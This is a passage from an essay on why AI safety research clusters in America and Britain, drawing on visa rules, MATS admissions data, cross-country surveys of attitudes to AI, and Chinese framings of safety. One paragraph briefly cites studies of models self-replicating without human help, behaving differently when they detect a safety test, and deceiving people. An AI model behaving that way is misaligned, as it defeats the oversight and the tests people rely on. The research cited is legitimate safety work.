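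Germans, Japanese and South Koreans can use the American visa waiver, but Chinese, Indian and Indonesian citizens can't. A visa delay could therefore easily stop a student in Hangzhou from attending, but it is a poor explanation for the lack of safety organisations in Tokyo or Seoul. If American visas were the main obstacle, Japan should be much better connected to the network than China. But the headcount lists five Chinese organisations and no Japanese ones, though organisations are only indirect evidence about individuals.

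MATS has eased the visa problem. Its deadline for summer 2026 was 18 January, more than four months before the programme began. According to MATS's *Summer 2025* page, the London office can probably take people who have trouble getting an American visa. This helps Chinese, Indian and Indonesian citizens less, because they need a visa for Britain too. Fellows can also take part remotely if their mentor agrees, though MATS strongly encourages them to come in person.

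Attending in person matters because fellows gain more than research skills. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2025 about what had helped them, 32 of the 123 respondents named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. People who had benefited from the programme were more likely to answer, and one person could name several benefits. Even so, résumés, connections and references together received more than twice as many mentions as skills. A remote fellow in Jakarta can get the résumé line and perhaps the reference, but she will probably make fewer connections.

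MATS also tends to keep people in the hubs. About three quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which is too long for a visa waiver. All 11 organisations that MATS named as sources of mentors for summer 2026 are American or British. The five university groups it lists as having taken on alumni are at Berkeley, New York University, MIT, Cambridge and Montreal. A fellow who wants to go home to Seoul afterwards may find no safety jobs there, even with a better CV.

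Visas restrict every kind of AI research, but someone who is refused one can still study computer vision with a good supervisor at home. AI control has far fewer supervisors outside the Bay Area and London. Visa refusals therefore hinder safety research more than computer vision, at least in the safety specialities that people can learn only through the network.

### Too few places, or too few people?

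MATS now turns away nearly everyone who applies. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025, according to *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. Counting only people who finished the application, the 2025 rate was about 7%. For summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 2,210 people completed applications and MATS made about 120 offers.

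MATS has no obvious shortage of supervisors either. For winter 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have room for 80. It has since become choosier about mentors too, accepting 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. With more money and desks, it could presumably train more people.

Many of the rejected applicants may not have been ready for research, however. In the summer 2026 round, 107 of the 1,373 applicants who gave their gender met the mentors' standard. If the same proportion of all 2,210 did, there would have been about

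2,210 × 107 ÷ 1,373 ≈ 172

suitable people for 120 places. That is a shortage of places, but a much smaller one than an acceptance rate of 5% suggests. The true number of suitable people is probably higher, since only about 600 applicants got as far as the mentors. A mentor with two places also has little reason to decide whether the ninth-best candidate would have been good enough.

A shortage of places affects Americans too, so it can explain the lack of researchers from elsewhere only if the places are harder for people from other countries to reach. They clearly are, because most are in two cities, many people need a visa to get there, and those who return home find few employers. Applications to the British alignment fund and the course in Tokyo show that there is demand well beyond those two cities.

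The network seems to be short mainly of positions. Capable people from outside the English-speaking countries do join, and many of them are then counted in the American and British totals. Others would probably join if there were jobs nearer home. Japan is a partial exception, because few people there apply even for the grants open to them.

Company hiring explains only a little of the low share of safety papers in Asia. China and India both publish a great deal of AI research, so neither country lacks places to do it. A professor in Hangzhou with a salary, students and computers can write a paper on robustness or explainability without a new job or a visa. Most of the shortage must come from the subjects that researchers and their departments choose when they already have the means to work on safety.

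## Do cultures see technological risk differently enough to matter?

Researchers tend to choose subjects that seem important to them and to the people around them. In a country where most people are hopeful about AI, a student hears fewer warnings about it, and a department has less reason to hire someone who studies deceptive models. Fewer researchers would then choose safety even if money, visas and English were no obstacle. Hopeful people have no reason to avoid AI research in general, so the shortage would be specific to safety. Attitudes could therefore explain Asia's low representation ratios more directly than industry pay or the burden of English.

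Another version of the argument is that cultures imagine machines differently. Astro Boy, the hero of a famous Japanese comic, is a robot who protects people, while the robot in the American film *The Terminator* comes to kill them. People who grew up expecting machines to be companions may find it strange to spend a career preparing for them to escape human control.

If either version is right, the public should be less worried in the countries that do relatively little safety research.

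### What the public thinks

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) asked more than 48,000 people in 47 countries how worried, optimistic and excited they felt about AI, and whether its benefits outweighed its risks. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) asked national samples in 25 countries, not including China, whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both.

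The table shows the share of people in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues who thought the benefits outweighed the risks, then the share in the survey by Poushter and colleagues who were more concerned than excited.

| Country | Benefits outweigh risks | More concerned than excited | Representation ratio in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Germany | 37% | 29% | 1.3 |
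| Canada | 32% | 45% | 1.1 |
| Britain | 37% | 39% | 1.0 |
| France | 33% | 35% | 0.9 |
| Italy | 41% | 50% | 0.8 |
| South Korea | 49% | 16% | at most about 0.6 |
| Japan | 41% | 28% | 0.5 |
| China | 69% | – | 0.5 |
| India | 55% | 19% | 0.4 |

The first column fits the cultural explanation rather well. The five countries where the fewest people think the benefits outweigh the risks also have the five highest safety ratios. A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings of the same countries agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated. With *n* countries, and a difference of *d* between each country's two ranks, the formula is

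1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

For the nine countries with an exact safety ratio, this comes to

1 − (6 × 26) ÷ (9 × 80) ≈ 0.78

But most of the agreement comes from the difference between Asia and the West. Among the six Western countries alone, the correlation falls to about 0.3, or to about zero if one ranks them by concern instead. Germans are much less likely than Italians to be mainly concerned about AI, yet Germany does relatively more safety research.

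The cultural explanation is weakest for China and Japan, which have the same representation ratio despite very different public attitudes to AI. Gillespie and colleagues found that 43% of people in China felt at least moderately worried about AI, compared with 70% in Japan, while more than 80% in China felt excited, compared with 37% in Japan. Singapore doesn't fit well either. Its people are more likely than the Japanese to think the benefits outweigh the risks (47%), but its ratio among highly cited safety papers is at least 1.

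The Japanese public doesn't seem to see AI as a friendly companion. Only Finland had a smaller share of people willing to trust AI systems. But answers depend heavily on how the question is worded, so surveys can be used to argue either that Japan fears AI or that it doesn't. When Gillespie and colleagues asked about specific risks, Japan tied with China for the lowest average concern of all 47 countries. In the survey by Poushter and colleagues, 55% of Japanese respondents were equally concerned and excited, which leaves few who were mainly concerned.

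Indians' low concern about AI may partly reflect unfamiliarity with it. Fewer than half of the Indians whom Poushter and colleagues surveyed had heard even a little about AI, and about a quarter chose none of the three answers. Only 16% were mainly excited, the same as in Japan. Gillespie and colleagues found much more enthusiasm in India, but 87% of their Indian respondents had a university degree. Their sample is probably more like the pool of potential AI researchers, but it doesn't represent the country as a whole well.

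Optimism about AI can also come from trust in the government. In India, 89% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% in the United States. When Gillespie and colleagues asked whether current laws and safeguards were adequate, the average answer was 5.2 out of 7 in China, 3.4 in the United States and 3.5 in Japan. Someone in China may think AI is dangerous but believe the state has it under control.

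These surveys are also a poor test of concern about frontier safety, because they measure worry about other risks. Gillespie and colleagues asked about 13 risks, including job loss, misinformation and cyberattacks, but not about AI systems escaping human control.

### From the average person to the specialist

Even a perfect survey of the public would be a weak guide to the number of safety researchers, because so few people take up this career. Suppose worry about AI follows a bell curve among a country's 100,000 science graduates, and only those at least three standard deviations above the average, about 135 people, go into safety. (A standard deviation measures how widely opinions are spread.) In an otherwise identical country where average worry is half a standard deviation lower, only about 23 people would pass the same threshold.

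So a modest difference in average worry between countries could in principle have a large effect on a small field. But the effect also depends on how much opinions vary within each country. If opinions in the second country are 20% more spread out, about 177 of its graduates are worried enough to change career, more than in the first country, even though people in the second country are less worried on average.

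People who work on AI safety don't mostly come from the groups that worry most about AI, so a group's average worry is a poor predictor of how many of its members join the field. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop describe about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through LessWrong. Men outnumbered women nine to one, and most of the researchers were under 30. Yet Poushter and colleagues found that in many of the 25 countries they surveyed, women were more likely than men to be mainly concerned about AI. Older people were more likely than younger ones to be mainly concerned in 18 of those countries, and people with less education also tended to be more concerned.

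Migration makes national averages even less useful. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 49% of the AI researchers surveyed came from Asia, but only 18% lived there. Another 15% came from North America, where 45% of those surveyed lived. A researcher who grew up in Chengdu and works in Toronto may have absorbed attitudes from both places, or mainly from her colleagues.

It would be better to ask AI researchers directly, as the research group AI Impacts has done several times. In its 2023 survey, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% on one version of the question, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many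 of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. If researchers in some countries find such questions stranger than those elsewhere do, more of them may decline, and the survey would make the world's researchers look more alike than they are.

Few AI researchers bring up existential risk when asked an open question about their worries. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts result, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more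 about fraud next year. But they show that the network's central concern is a minority interest among AI researchers, whatever their nationality.

Karanam doesn't break the answers down by region. Berg and colleagues looked at geography, but the one difference they later described, between alignment researchers in cities and those elsewhere, has no obvious bearing on national culture.

Panels of specialists include too few people from Asia to reveal much about cultural differences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Only 17 of the 211 experts who gave their region were in Asia. Even if those 17 were a random sample, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

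### Safety, security and the 45-degree line

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. A researcher in Beijing who wants to stop a chatbot from obeying a malicious prompt therefore doesn't have to decide which of the two she is working on until she translates her abstract into English, when she may choose "security".

That choice can remove her paper from a count. Yong and colleagues' search for "safe" and "safety", for example, would have missed a paper that used only the word "secure". ETO's classifier is more flexible, though it too learned partly from keywords. The ambiguity can also inflate a count, since a search for *anquan* papers in a Chinese database would pick up a good deal of ordinary cybersecurity.

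Labels would have to hide a great many papers to account for China's low ratio. Suppose ETO's classifier finds 80% of the safety papers written without Chinese institutions, about its overall rate, but only a fraction *r* of the Chinese ones, and mislabels other papers equally often for both. China has 12% of the papers it marks as safety and 25% of all AI papers. For China's true share of safety papers to be 25% as well,

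(12 ÷ *r*) ÷ (12 ÷ *r* + 88 ÷ 0.8) = 0.25

which gives an *r* of about 0.33. The classifier would have to miss two thirds of Chinese safety papers but only a fifth of everyone else's. That is hard to believe of papers with English abstracts, many of them on standard subjects such as robustness. A smaller undercount is quite likely.

Chinese researchers also have their own way of describing what safety is for. In 2024 Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab told the World AI Conference that capability and safety should rise together along a "45-degree line". On a graph of safety against capability, this means each gain in capability should come with an equal gain in safety. On Cognitive Revolution, Labenz calls this the organising idea of Chinese AI safety. He thinks China is visibly below the line, and found that people in the field there didn't much dispute it.

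Capability and safety have no common unit, so the slope depends on how one scores them, and a developer could move a model onto the line by choosing an easier safety test. Still, the slogan may affect how researchers present their work. A team that makes a model both more capable and less likely to deceive its users can describe the project as progress on the line, and may not think of itself as a safety team.

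Some people in the network would distrust a project like that because it also advances capabilities, but they may be less typical than they seem. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers generally thought alignment and capability work were compatible, but wrongly expected their colleagues to disagree. A newcomer from Beijing could easily make the same mistake. There may be more disagreement about speed, since roughly two thirds of these researchers seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development. A country below Zhou's line could get back to it by slowing down, but the slogan makes it sound as if nobody will have to.

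### Similar papers, different conversations

Labenz found close matches between recent Chinese papers and Western ones, which suggests that Chinese researchers do not see the dangers of AI very differently. One Chinese team tested whether models could copy themselves without human help, which the American group Palisade Research also studies. *Evaluation Faking* examines whether models behave differently when they recognise a safety test, as researchers at Anthropic have done. *DeceptionBench* measures how models deceive people, much like work by Apollo Research in London. Zhou himself supervised a paper whose opening paragraph cites Guaranteed Safe AI, a research agenda from the English-speaking network.

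Labenz found one match in a talk at an event connected with the 2026 World AI Conference. The slides described a Chinese project to confine a model's dangerous knowledge to particular components, so that its developers could switch them off. The method closely resembled work by AE Studio (the American company that surveyed the alignment researchers) and Anthropic. The podcast's own search in English and Chinese found no written version of the project, so it won't be included in counts of papers.

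A search for papers with "safety" in their titles would miss six of the eight published Chinese papers that Labenz discusses. It would also miss the American work on confining dangerous knowledge.

These matches are good evidence that some Chinese researchers share the network's concerns, but weaker evidence of how many do. Labenz chose the papers because they resembled Western ones, and they are a small part of what Chinese researchers publish. A fairer test would take a hundred Chinese and a hundred Western papers at random, remove the names and ask specialists to guess where each came from. Some of the similarity is presumably imitation, but researchers who found the subject alien would be unlikely to imitate work on it.

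Chinese and American researchers do seem to talk about AI risk differently outside their papers. Labenz asked a Chinese professor who had published extensively on AI safety whether, over lunch, colleagues compared their estimates of the probability of doom. The professor said no and asked, with apparent curiosity, "do Americans do that?"

Many American professors would probably be just as surprised. Karanam's results suggest that few AI researchers anywhere think first of extinction, so the lunches in Berkeley may be unusual. The conversations there could still keep people out of the network. A visiting researcher from abroad who has written three good papers on deceptive models may sit through a discussion of whether the chance of extinction is 20% or 60% and conclude that she doesn't fit in. A visitor from Ohio might conclude the same, but he could come back more easily.

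Views also differ on where the danger lies. In American debates, people often ask what the worst-intentioned user could do with a model that anyone can download. Chinese regulators concentrate on the companies that offer AI services to the public, partly because very few people can run the largest models themselves. Labenz thinks both sides have a point, but he also thinks Chinese officials and researchers underestimate the risk to other countries. China may be able to remove a dangerous model from its own internet, which most governments can't do. A young researcher in Beijing might therefore have less reason to study the misuse of downloadable models but plenty of reason to study how to monitor a chatbot.

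Ancient traditions seem to matter less. Labenz repeatedly asked whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian thought, and found nobody. One professor said his generation was probably the weakest in Chinese history on traditional philosophy, because "we're all engineers". The Chinese researchers Labenz met mostly wanted models that follow clear rules and accept correction, which many people in California want too. A few weeks of conversations can't show that Confucianism has no influence, but its age alone isn't enough evidence that it explains a shortage of robustness papers in Hangzhou.

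### Can attitudes explain the growth?

Deep cultural attitudes change slowly, but Chinese output of frontier safety papers has grown more than ninefold in under three years. If public feeling explained that growth, worry about AI should have risen sharply in China at about the same time.

Public worry about AI in China seems to have fallen while frontier safety research there was already growing fast. Gillespie and colleagues compared 17 countries in 2022 and 2024, with new samples each time. Average worry across all of them rose from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, but in China it fell from 2.6 to 2.4. The Chinese public did become slightly less sure that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks (from 5.4 to 5.2 out of 7), but such a small change can hardly explain the growth in research.

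In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Yet up to 2024, the number of AI safety papers grew more slowly in the United States than in any other country in ETO's top ten.

India fits the cultural explanation better. The share of Indians who thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks fell from 72% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, and India had the fastest growth in AI safety papers. But much of that growth could have come before opinion changed.

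An optimistic public could still be keeping the number of Chinese safety papers lower than it would otherwise be, even as other causes make it grow rapidly. The surveys can't rule this out. Researchers may also have become more worried while the public became less so. Interviews with a few dozen Chinese researchers who moved into safety after 2023 would help to show whether they had changed their minds about AI or safety had simply become a good subject for a paper.
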